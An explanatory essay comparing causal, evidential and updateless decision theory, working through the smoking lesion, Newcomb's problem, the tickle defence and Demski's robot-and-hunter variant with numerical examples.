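# Updateless decision theory and the variables an agent cannot observe while it decides

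## What do causal, evidential and updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure what will come of them. The agent can be a person, a firm or a program. It needs only beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each possible outcome is for the agent. The usual advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

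That advice is ambiguous because "the probability of an outcome if I do this" has more than one meaning. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence, so an EDT agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had acted that way. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an intervention, so a CDT agent asks what the act would cause, holding fixed everything it can't influence. For most choices this makes no difference. Studying, for example, both makes a student more likely to pass and gives her good reason to expect that she will. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

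Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can disagree only when a hidden variable influences the agent's choice, meaning one that the agent's beliefs cannot reflect before it chooses. Some philosophers and computer scientists have hoped to avoid this disagreement with the updateless approach, in which the agent chooses a complete plan before it observes anything and then sticks to it. If planning ahead always led to the same plan under CDT and EDT, it would hardly matter which of them an agent used.

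### Conditioning and intervening

The difference is clearest in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that run from causes to their effects and never form a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The probability of one complete state of affairs, in which every variable has a value, is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

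Suppose a causal network has arrows from air pressure to the barometer and to the weather. Someone who sees the needle drop should expect a storm, but someone who turns the needle by hand should not. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994, posted online in 2013) uses the barometer to point out that ordinary conditional probability cannot distinguish these cases, since both people would condition on the same event, "the barometer reading is x". Conditioning on an event means discarding every state of affairs in which it fails and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. This carries information against the arrows as well as along them, from the barometer back to pressure and then on to the storm.

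Pearl's alternative is an operation he writes do(x). It overrides the mechanism that normally sets the variable and leaves all the other mechanisms alone. This means erasing the arrows into the variable on the diagram and fixing its value, and dropping that variable's table from the product in the arithmetic. Only variables downstream of it can then change, so turning the needle does not change the pressure.

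In his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same contrast in ordinary supposition. If we suppose that Nazi Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never did. If we suppose instead that Germany *had* had them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. EDT uses the first, indicative kind of supposition, which corresponds to conditioning, and CDT uses the second, subjunctive kind.

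### The two rules

Write *a* for the act, *U* for utility and *s* for a hidden state. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define such a state as information that the agent cannot get at when it decides but that may influence both the decision and what follows. Their network has arrows from *s* to the act, from *s* to the outcome, and from the act to the outcome. On that network the rules are:

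CDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σₛ P(s) · E[U | s, a]

EDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σₛ P(s | a) · E[U | s, a]

The term E[U | s, a] is the utility the agent expects from the act if the hidden state is *s*. It is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from *s* to *a*, so a CDT agent keeps the probability of *s* that it had all along. Conditioning leaves that arrow in place, so an EDT agent revises its view of *s* by Bayes' theorem:

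P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a)

The fraction P(a | s) / P(a) compares how likely the act is in state *s* with how likely it is overall. If the fraction equals one for every *s*, the act is no evidence about the hidden state and the rules coincide. They also coincide if each act has the same payoff in every state, because then the weights do not matter. The rules can therefore conflict only if the hidden state is related to both the agent's act and its payoff.

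P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero, which will matter later. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, even if the agent's actual policy is deterministic. CDT has several versions, which Paul Weirich surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The formula above follows Brian Skyrms, who separates the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot and averages over the latter with their unconditional probabilities.

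Why prefer either? The case for CDT is that a choice under my control should not change my mind about things it does not affect, and that deliberation should aim at good outcomes, not at signs of them. The defender of EDT can reply that an act which is likelier under some hidden states than others simply *is* information about them, whatever the causal story. EDT also gets by with probabilities alone, whereas CDT needs a notion of causal influence that philosophers have never agreed how to analyse. (Schwarz recalls that Bertrand Russell wanted to throw the word "cause" out of philosophy altogether.)

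### The smoking lesion

Schwarz writes that tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the idea that smoking does not cause cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both the disease and the wish to smoke. Skyrms based a decision problem on this fiction in 1980. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and the agent can neither observe the lesion nor do anything about it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls the problem the most-discussed example of its kind.

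Suppose half the population carries the lesion. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and non-carriers with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.9 and non-carriers with probability 0.1, whether or not they smoke. The agent values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

If the agent has the lesion, smoking is worth 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80 and abstaining is worth −90. If it doesn't, smoking is worth 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 and abstaining is worth −10. Smoking is better by 10 either way. A CDT agent weights the two cases equally, because the probability of the lesion is 0.5 and its choice can't change that.

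The EDT agent uses the probability of the lesion given each act. Smokers make up half the population (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so by Bayes' theorem the probability of the lesion is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 given smoking and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 given abstaining. Smoking therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × 0 = −64, and abstaining has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−10) = −26.

| Act | Value with the lesion | Value without it | CDT score | EDT score |
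|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | 0 | −40 | −64 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 | −50 | −26 |

So the CDT agent smokes and the EDT agent abstains. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, interprets such scores as averages over a population. People who smoke average −64 and people who don't average −26. But making everybody smoke would give an average of −40, and making everybody stop would give −50. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause makes two groups differ in ways that their behaviour does not explain.

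Even a weak correlation is enough to make the EDT agent abstain from smoking. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100, so the agent abstains whenever smoking would raise its probability of cancer by more than ten percentage points. Here the probability rises by 48 points, from 0.26 to 0.74. If carriers smoked with probability 0.57 and non-carriers with probability 0.43, the rise would still be about 11 points, and the agent would still abstain. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) analyzes a similar case in which smoking is worth only +5, and calculates a value of −60 for smoking and −26 for abstaining.

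Most people who consider the problem side with CDT here, since abstaining only spares the agent some bad news. But the EDT score depends on the agent having no better evidence of its own condition than the act itself. According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent who notices a craving will smoke after all, because the craving already provides that evidence. *When to take one box, when to take two* reports a remark by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that someone who can sense such a "tickle" isn't in a real smoking lesion case. In a real case, the agent can observe neither the lesion nor its influence on the choice.

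### Newcomb's problem

Many people have the opposite sympathies in Newcomb's problem, the best-known conflict between the theories. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both.

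| Act | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The hidden state is now the prediction. Whatever probability a CDT agent assigns to each prediction, it calculates that taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. An EDT agent that trusts the predictor to be right 95 per cent of the time calculates, as Schwarz does, an expected payoff of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 for one box and 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000 for both, so it takes one. It would do the same at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

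Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the predictor gave one-boxers a better pair of options before they acted. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem that the formulas above do not show. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment causes the million to be there. The same agent will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because the commitment cannot remove a lesion that is already there.

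### Choosing a policy in advance

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. An agent that will see a red or a green light and can then turn left or right has four possible policies, such as "left on red, right on green". If an agent will observe nothing, its policy is just an act.

A CDT or EDT agent normally updates its beliefs on what it observes, then chooses the best act. An updateless agent chooses the best policy according to the beliefs it held before any observation. It then does what the policy prescribes for what it observes, even if another act would score higher given that observation. Wei Dai introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes an agent that has access to its own source code and must choose an output for its input.

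Updateless decision theory differs from CDT and EDT in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An ordinary CDT or EDT agent that sees two full boxes will take both. It can already see the million, so leaving the thousand would neither cause the million to be there nor give further evidence that it is. A competent predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT and EDT agents with advance notice of the problem would both commit themselves to leaving the thousand. An updateless agent needs no separate commitment, because it already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to.

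The word "updateless" does not specify how an agent scores its policies. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski uses it only for the result of applying some other decision theory to the choice of a policy as soon as the agent comes into being. Updateless CDT treats that choice as an intervention, while updateless EDT treats it as evidence. In this sense, which is the relevant one here, the two can recommend different policies, just as ordinary CDT and EDT recommend different acts.

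### Using a variable and knowing it

An agent can "have access to" a variable in two senses. The computation that picks its act may use the variable, or its beliefs may include it. Usually both are true. For example, hunger makes food more attractive to a person, who also knows they are hungry.

Demski, however, imagines agents that calculate correctly with their own utility functions but have no beliefs about which utility functions those are. Such an agent's choice depends on the variable, so the act is more likely under some of the variable's values than under others, but the agent's beliefs still spread probability over all of them. P(s | a) therefore differs from P(s), which means the act gives the agent evidence about the variable. If the payoffs also depend on that variable, CDT and EDT can recommend different acts.

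A variable can influence a choice even if the agent doesn't use it in deciding. Everitt and colleagues suggest that looking at cat pictures online may be a way of procrastinating and also evidence of bad air in the room. The air affects the person making the choice, even though they don't consider air quality when deciding whether to look at the pictures.

The arguments about CDT, EDT and updatelessness involve several kinds of hidden variable. One is the utility function, as in Demski's case. Another is the agent's own decision, which determines what the agent does but which its beliefs cannot simply contain while it is still deliberating. A third is the result of a calculation the agent could do but has not yet done, such as its chance of success. A commenter on Demski's post noted that this differs from the utility function, since an agent can hardly use a result it has not computed. A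 fourth is an execution error, where the agent chooses one act but a fault makes it perform another.

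## Why do the two theories agree when every input to the decision is known?

Since the CDT and EDT formulas differ only in their weights, subtracting the CDT score from the EDT score leaves

EDT(a) − CDT(a) = Σₛ [P(s | a) − P(s)] · E[U | s, a]

The bracket is the amount by which the act changes the agent's opinion about *s*, and the other factor is what the act is worth if *s* is true. In the smoking lesion, smoking raises the agent's probability for the lesion from 0.5 to 0.8, so the difference for smoking is 0.3 × (−80) − 0.3 × 0 = −24. Abstaining lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, so the difference for abstaining is −0.3 × (−90) + 0.3 × (−10) = +24. CDT scores smoking 10 points above abstaining. Together the two differences shift the comparison by 48 points, so EDT scores smoking 38 points below abstaining.

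By Bayes' theorem, the same sum is the covariance, over the hidden states, between P(a | s) / P(a) and E[U | s, a]. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so if people mostly smoke in the states where smokers do badly, it is negative and EDT gives smoking a lower value. The next step is to find what an agent would have to know for this covariance to be zero.

### Screening off

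The two theories agree if the agent knows the direct causes of its own act. Suppose that before choosing, the agent learns the values *k* of all the act's parents, which are the variables with an arrow into the act. Let *s* be the values of all the other variables that are not downstream of the act, such as a lesion or a prediction already made.

To find P(s, k, a), multiply one entry from each variable's table and add up the products over all the values of the downstream variables. The entries for the downstream variables sum to one and drop out. The entry for the act is P(a | k), since *k* covers all of its parents. The remaining entries multiply to P(s, k), because nothing in *s* or *k* depends on the act. So

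P(s, k, a) = P(s, k) · P(a | k)

Now divide by P(k, a), which is P(k) · P(a | k). The factor P(a | k) cancels:

P(s | k, a) = P(s, k) / P(k) = P(s | k)

Once the agent knows *k*, it learns nothing more about *s* from its act. That is, *k* screens off the act from *s*, so every bracket in the difference formula is zero.

Both agents also calculate the same payoffs for a given act and a given *s*, because intervening on the act, like conditioning on it, leaves the tables of the downstream variables unchanged. Since the weights are equal too, both agents give each act the same score.

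*Smoking Lesion Steelman* takes this as a possible justification for CDT. An ideal agent could condition on all the inputs to its decision and would get the same answer from either theory. An imperfect agent can't, and CDT corrects for that by cutting the links that full knowledge would have screened off. (Demski recalls the idea from an academic paper but could not find it again.)

The agent doesn't need to know about the lesion itself. If the lesion affects the act only through some later variable, knowing that variable is enough. The agent doesn't need to know every influence on the act either. For example, it can be unaware of a stranger's offer of a cigarette, which also makes smoking more likely, if such offers are unrelated to lesions and cancer.

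The cancellation divides by P(a | k), so it works only if that probability isn't zero. But an agent that knows all its inputs and calculates a fixed function of them can perform only one act given those inputs, so every other act has probability zero. Demski's agents avoid this by epsilon-exploration, which gives every act at least a small probability epsilon. The proof then works as long as whatever triggers the exploration is unrelated to the hidden states.

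### An urge to smoke

The smoking lesion problem can illustrate this result with numbers if it includes an urge to smoke. The lesion causes the urge and affects smoking only through it. The probability of the urge is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. People smoke with probability 0.875 if they have the urge and 0.125 if they don't. Carriers of the lesion therefore smoke with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, and non-carriers with probability 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are the same as in the original problem, and the payoffs are also unchanged.

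An agent that feels the urge puts the probability of the lesion at 0.9. Half the population carries the lesion, so among people with the urge, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is 0.9 × 0.875 to 0.1 × 0.875 for those who smoke and 0.9 × 0.125 to 0.1 × 0.125 for those who abstain. Both ratios are nine to one, so choosing to smoke or abstain doesn't change the probability. Under either theory, smoking is therefore worth 0.9 × (−80) + 0.1 × 0 = −72, and abstaining is worth 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × (−10) = −82. An agent that notices it has no urge puts the probability of the lesion at 0.1, which makes smoking worth −8 and abstaining worth −18.

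| What the agent knows | Theory | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the urge | CDT and EDT | −72 | −82 |
| It has no urge | CDT and EDT | −8 | −18 |
| Nothing about the urge | CDT | −40 | −50 |
| Nothing about the urge | EDT | −64 | −26 |

The bottom two rows are averages of the top two. CDT weights the urge and its absence at 0.5 each for both acts. EDT's weights depend on the act, because 87.5 per cent of smokers have the urge and only 12.5 per cent of abstainers do. Its scores are 0.875 × (−72) + 0.125 × (−8) = −64 for smoking and 0.125 × (−82) + 0.875 × (−18) = −26 for abstaining. This is confounding again, since EDT compares smokers who mostly have the urge with abstainers who mostly don't, although smoking is better by 10 both for people with the urge and for people without it.

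The urge leaves the agent with a one-in-ten doubt about whether it has the lesion, and the agent could learn more from a scan. But once the agent knows about the urge, the act gives it no further evidence about the lesion. *Egan and Agents* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have found that a pre-migraine state causes both the headache and a tendency to eat chocolate. Coco may have no idea whether today's appetite is the ordinary kind or the pre-migraine kind. But if the strength of his appetite is the only input to his choice, and he knows how strong it is, then eating the chocolate gives him no further evidence about which kind it is, and EDT recommends eating it.

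### The tickle defence

The tickle defence of EDT rests on this result. The "tickle" is whatever the agent can feel of the cause acting on it. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) gives a version of Newcomb's problem with a literal tickle, which you feel in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. You would then know what the box holds, so taking both boxes would no longer be evidence that the million is missing.

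The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the defence at length. In the introduction to *Rational Decision and Causality*, he says that he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theorists would. Unlike them, he thinks that EDT, properly applied, also recommends this. If he is right, we can get the causal theory's advice from a theory that uses no causal notions.

No one feels a tickle in the finger in Newcomb's problem, so Eells needs something the agent can always notice, and he proposes her own beliefs and desires. Suppose a common cause, such as the lesion, makes a rational person smoke. Eells assumes that it must do so by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act, and that she believes it works this way. If she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, she knows the last link between the lesion and the act, and the proof above applies.

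Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists what the argument takes for granted. A rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent knows that they do. It is fully aware, or aware enough, of all three. And any tendency to slip between choosing and acting must be symmetric, since the cause might otherwise get at the act by that route. With *R* for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, *CC* for the common cause and *A* for the act, Eells's conclusion is that

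Pr(CC | A & R) = Pr(CC | not-A & R)

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT, gave a related version in 1981. Huttegger quotes him as saying that the beliefs and desires that count are those the agent has at the end of deliberation, when it also knows something about the choice it is about to make.

Even if smoking is no evidence of a lesion, it might still be evidence of cancer by some other path. Eells's original argument ruled this out by assuming that a common cause and its effects form a "conjunctive fork", which means that the effects are no evidence about each other once we know whether the cause is present. This holds by construction in the smoking lesion problem, because carriers get cancer with probability 0.9 whether or not they smoke. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*,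 arguing that EDT presupposes a view of rational deliberation rather than a view of causes.

The defence looks easiest to make for an AI system, because a program with an explicit utility function can apparently read what it values, while a person may be unsure what she wants. Suppose the lesion's counterpart is a fault that makes some programs value "smoking". A program that finds a positive value for smoking in its own utility function already has the evidence of the fault that smoking would provide. Once it updates on that value, it will smoke, as a CDT program would.

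Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from the agent's psychology, and the agent knows everything in its psychology that bears on the choice. Given that knowledge, the prediction is independent of the act, so EDT takes both boxes. Eells counts this as a success for the defence, but people who like EDT because it takes one box lose that reason when the agent has full self-knowledge.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

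*Egan and Agents* quotes David Lewis, a founder of CDT, accusing EDT of "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own desires. But he thought decision theory should also apply to the partly rational. Someone who is unsure what she wants may still need to choose, and we can ask which choice is rational for her. If EDT gives her bad advice, that is a fault in the theory, even if a more self-aware person would get better advice.

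I don't think a defender of EDT can dismiss this as a demand that the theory cope with confused people, and Eells did not. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as saying that a decision theory should preferably also apply to "less sophisticated agents". Armendt doubts that either assumption about self-knowledge is an obvious principle of practical rationality.

The urge example shows how much self-knowledge the defence needs. Suppose the agent has only an impression of whether it has the urge, which is right 90 per cent of the time and doesn't itself influence the act. An agent under the impression that it has the urge assigns a probability of 0.9 to having it. Smoking would raise this to about 0.98, and abstaining would lower it to about 0.56. The probability of cancer is then 0.81 given smoking and 0.54 given abstaining. EDT scores smoking at −71 and abstaining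 at −54, so the agent abstains, although CDT still puts smoking ahead by 10. With these payoffs, the EDT agent starts to smoke only when its impressions are right a little over 97 per cent of the time. Below that, the stakes are high enough, and the act is still strong enough evidence of the urge, that the agent abstains.

Some influences on a decision cause no feeling at all. In Sobel's popcorn problem, a man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go to buy some if the word flashes and stay in his seat if it doesn't. Going is therefore a strong sign that there is popcorn.

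Sobel gives no numbers, but suppose going is worth +10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Suppose also that the probability of popcorn is 0.05 overall and 0.95 given that he goes. Under CDT, going scores 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9 and staying scores −0.1, so he should stay. Under EDT, going scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9 and staying scores just below zero, so he should go. The signal is a parent of his act, and by design he is not aware of it.

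Eells could answer that the man will learn more as he deliberates, by watching his own inclinations. Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that after enough of this self-observation the act is no longer evidence about the popcorn. But along the way the man inclines towards going, takes this as a sign that he will go, and becomes surer that there is popcorn, until he is nearly certain of it whatever he does. EDT and CDT both use these final beliefs, so they agree that he should go, even though he has never seen the signal and the vendor has probably still sold out.

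Sobel thinks that defenders of the tickle defense overlooked this because they concentrated on problems like Newcomb's, where one act is better in every state. Smoking, too, beats abstaining by 10 at every probability of the lesion, so once the agent stops treating its act as evidence, even a badly mistaken belief about the lesion won't lead it to the wrong act. In the popcorn problem, however, the best act depends on the probability. The screening-off result guarantees that the theories agree if the agent has actually observed the causes of its act, but not that an agent which has merely stopped treating its act as evidence has sensible beliefs.

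Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a separate attack, *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong*, in 1983, and Eells replied to it in 1985.

### The same result for policies

The proof doesn't depend on whether the agent chooses an act or a policy. If the agent knows the direct causes of its choice of policy, updateless CDT and updateless EDT agree on the score of every policy. The agent must therefore know whatever influences the choice when it makes it, such as its initial beliefs and its utility function. It doesn't need to know its later observations, because they come after the choice and can't cause it.

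A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that the two updateless theories are the same for any agent with access to its own internal states immediately before it runs the decision calculation. On a suitable causal graph, those states are the only nodes with arrows into the node for the calculation's output, so cutting the arrows changes nothing if the agent knows the states' values.

Demski replied that the claim was plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good idea of what causal graphs look like under logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not worked out, such as the output of a program on a known input. An agent can know its own code and all its inputs and still not know what it will decide until it has finished deciding.

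In Newcomb's problem, whether the two theories agree depends on how the graph is drawn. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, and the graph has a node for the program's output, with arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. If the agent's choice is the output node, its parents are the program's inputs, which the agent knows. The agent then takes one box under both CDT and EDT, because the prediction is downstream of the choice. But if the choice is the physical act of reaching for the boxes, its parent is the output node, whose value the agent hasn't yet calculated. That parent is a hidden variable, and the agent takes two boxes under CDT and one under EDT. The graph is harder to draw if the predictor runs a different program that tends to give the same answers, because the two programs' outputs are mathematical facts, and it is unclear which way an arrow between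 them should point, or whether there should be one.

The commenter answered that the only arrows worth drawing run from an input *x* to the result *f(x)*, but conceded that this was an intuition. The commenter still thought that anyone who wants to separate the theories must either produce a plausible graph without this structure or describe an agent that cannot see its own internal states, which the commenter regarded as bad design. The challenge seems fair to me, though the two ways of drawing Newcomb's problem suggest that the first option is more viable than the commenter implied.

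### Can an EDT agent be in the smoking lesion case?

The smoker in the original smoking lesion problem is the obvious example of an agent that cannot see its internal states. On LessWrong, the forum where Demski's post appeared, that problem had become a more popular argument for CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the reply that EDT agents end up richer doesn't work when a population of abstainers does worse than a population of smokers.

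But *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argues that the classic case is ill-posed. The case stipulates that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, and the question is what an EDT agent should do. Given that stipulation, EDT agents don't smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. So if the people in the case are EDT agents, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke, which contradicts the stipulation.

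Suppose a population of EDT agents starts out with the same payoffs and beliefs, including the figures of 0.8 and 0.2, and each agent explores at random with a small probability that is independent of the lesion. At first only the explorers smoke, and they are as likely to be non-carriers as carriers, so in the new statistics smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. An EDT agent that believes these statistics scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. Once everyone but the explorers smokes, smoking is still not evidence of the lesion, and no agent has a reason to change. The only stable outcome is therefore that EDT agents smoke, as CDT agents do.

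The urge example has the same flaw. Both theories recommend smoking whether or not the agent has the urge, so an agent that follows either theory will smoke in both cases. The smoking probabilities of 0.875 in one case and 0.125 in the other can only describe people who decide in some other way. Similarly, if Sobel's cinema-goer goes because of an EDT calculation, he would have gone without the signal, so his going is not evidence of popcorn.

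The classic case becomes consistent if the statistics come from ordinary people and the EDT agent is an exception, but the agent then loses its reason to apply the statistics to itself. The statistic that most smokers carry the lesion describes people whose smoking the lesion influences. An agent that knows it will choose by calculating from payoffs that are the same with and without the lesion has no reason to think its own smoking is a symptom of the lesion. If the agent is unsure whether it is such an exception, its smoking would still be some evidence that it has the lesion.

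Another way is to let the lesion change what people want, so that carriers enjoy smoking and non-carriers don't. They could then all be EDT agents and still behave differently, because they would put different utilities into the same formula. But an agent that knows its own utilities already has the evidence about the lesion that its choice would otherwise provide (its "tickle"), so it will smoke if it enjoys smoking. For EDT to go wrong in a consistent version of this case, the lesion has to change the utilities the agent calculates with without changing its beliefs about them.

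## What happens when an agent's beliefs cannot see its own utility function?

The robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calculate with utilities they have no beliefs about. (A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski wanted a smoking lesion problem that a population of EDT agents could actually be in. In his version, any correlation between smoking and death has to come from the robots' own decisions instead of being stipulated.

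### Two modules and no introspection

Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs about the world. In an EDT robot these are a probability distribution, and a CDT robot has causal beliefs as well. The decision module combines the beliefs with the utility function to give every act its EDT or CDT score, and the robot performs the act with the highest score.

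Only the decision module has the utility function. The robot can't read its own source code, and its epistemic module can't observe the decision module's computation. A person whose reasoning favoured smoking because it is pleasant would probably notice a craving, and the tickle defence would apply. The robot's epistemic module gets no such evidence, so it can infer the robot's preferences only from its actions.

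The robots are otherwise well informed. They know that there are two kinds of robot, how many there are of each, and what each kind wants.

### The hunter

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The rest value it at −1, because they get nothing out of it and tobacco costs money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100.

A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers. He destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes, and spares the others. The robots can't remove or hide their serial numbers, and they have never seen the list, so a robot can't tell from its own number whether it is listed.

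| Robot and act | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and spares every non-lover. The decision module still needs them because the robot's beliefs don't settle which kind it is. A smoke-lover's decision module counts the +10 in both columns because its own utility function is the only one it can use.

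Here the love of smoking corresponds to the lesion, and the hunter to cancer. Smoking does no harm, and a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking, whatever the hunter does.

A CDT smoke-lover assigns probability 0.5 to being on the list whichever act it considers. It scores smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. A CDT non-lover scores smoking at −51 and abstaining at −50, so it abstains.

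### Why EDT smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke

An EDT smoke-lover treats its act as evidence about whether it is on the list. Its scores are

Smoke: 10 − 100 × P(lover | smoke)

Abstain: −100 × P(lover | abstain)

Smoking has higher expected utility than abstaining if P(lover | smoke) exceeds P(lover | abstain) by less than 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the robot is indifferent, and above that abstaining is better. The threshold is the utility gained from smoking divided by the utility lost from being destroyed, 10/100. If smoking were worth more than 100, no evidence could lead a smoke-lover to abstain.

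A non-lover would want to smoke only if P(lover | abstain) exceeded P(lover | smoke) by more than 0.01. That would require smoke-lovers to smoke less often than non-lovers, but in that case smoke-lovers would have even more reason to smoke than non-lovers. So non-lovers smoke only when they explore, at the small rate ε that keeps P(lover | smoke) defined.

The smoke-lovers' smoking rate is harder to work out, because the conditional probabilities depend on what the other smoke-lovers do. The answer has to be an equilibrium, a set of smoking rates at which no robot has a reason to act differently.

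Suppose smoke-lovers, too, smoke only when they explore. Then half of all smokers and half of all abstainers are smoke-lovers, so smoking is no evidence of whether a robot is a smoke-lover. An EDT smoke-lover scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, just as a CDT robot does, so every smoke-lover starts smoking.

Suppose that all smoke-lovers smoke except when they explore, and that ε is 0.01. Smoke-lovers then make up 99 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of abstainers. Smoking scores 10 − 99 = −89 and abstaining scores −1, so every smoke-lover stops smoking.

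The equilibrium lies between these extremes. As smoke-lovers smoke more, P(lover | smoke) rises and P(lover | abstain) falls, so the gap between them widens and equals 0.1 at exactly one smoking rate. Almost every robot still abstains at that rate, which keeps P(lover | abstain) close to 0.5. P(lover | smoke) is therefore about 0.6, which means about three smoke-lovers for every two non-lovers among the smokers. The two kinds of robot are equally common and non-lovers smoke at rate ε, so smoke-lovers smoke at about 1.5ε.

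With 10,000 robots of each kind and ε = 0.01, about 100 non-lovers and 150 smoke-lovers smoke. A smoke-lover scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at about −50. CDT scores smoking at −40. Treating the act as evidence lowers that score by 10 points, which equals the value of smoking.

To see why robots facing a tie would smoke at one particular rate, Demski suggests imagining a very small amount of noise in their calculations. Abstaining then scores very slightly higher than smoking for smoke-lovers, and the noise makes them smoke in about 1 in 200 decisions, on top of their exploration. If they smoked more than this, smoking would be stronger evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover, and the noise would make fewer of them smoke. Non-lovers score smoking 11 points below abstaining, so a little noise never makes them smoke.

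EDT smoke-lovers therefore mostly avoid smoking, even though they would enjoy it, because smoking would be evidence that they are smoke-lovers. They can smoke a little only because non-lovers sometimes smoke when exploring, which weakens that evidence. Halving the exploration rate ε would halve the number of non-lovers who smoke, so smoke-lovers would have to halve their own smoking to keep the evidence equally weak.

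### Other proportions of smoke-lovers

A commenter on the post, who had not found this result obvious, worked out the equilibrium for any share *n* of smoke-lovers in the population. If nearly all robots abstain, P(lover | abstain) is about *n*, so P(lover | smoke) has to be *n* + 0.1. If smoke-lovers smoke at *k* times the rate ε, then

P(lover | smoke) = kn / (kn + 1 − n)

Setting this equal to *n* + 0.1 and solving for *k* gives

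k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

For *n* = 0.5, this is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, as before. (There is an exception if smoke-lovers are very rare. If exploring non-lovers outnumber them by more than nine to one, all the smoke-lovers can smoke and still stay below the threshold.)

The formula holds for *n* below 0.9. Above that, *n* + 0.1 is more than 1, so it cannot be a probability. With 95 per cent smoke-lovers, for example, even if smoking proved that a robot was a smoke-lover, the probability that it was one would rise only from 0.95 to 1. The robot would lose 5 points and gain 10.

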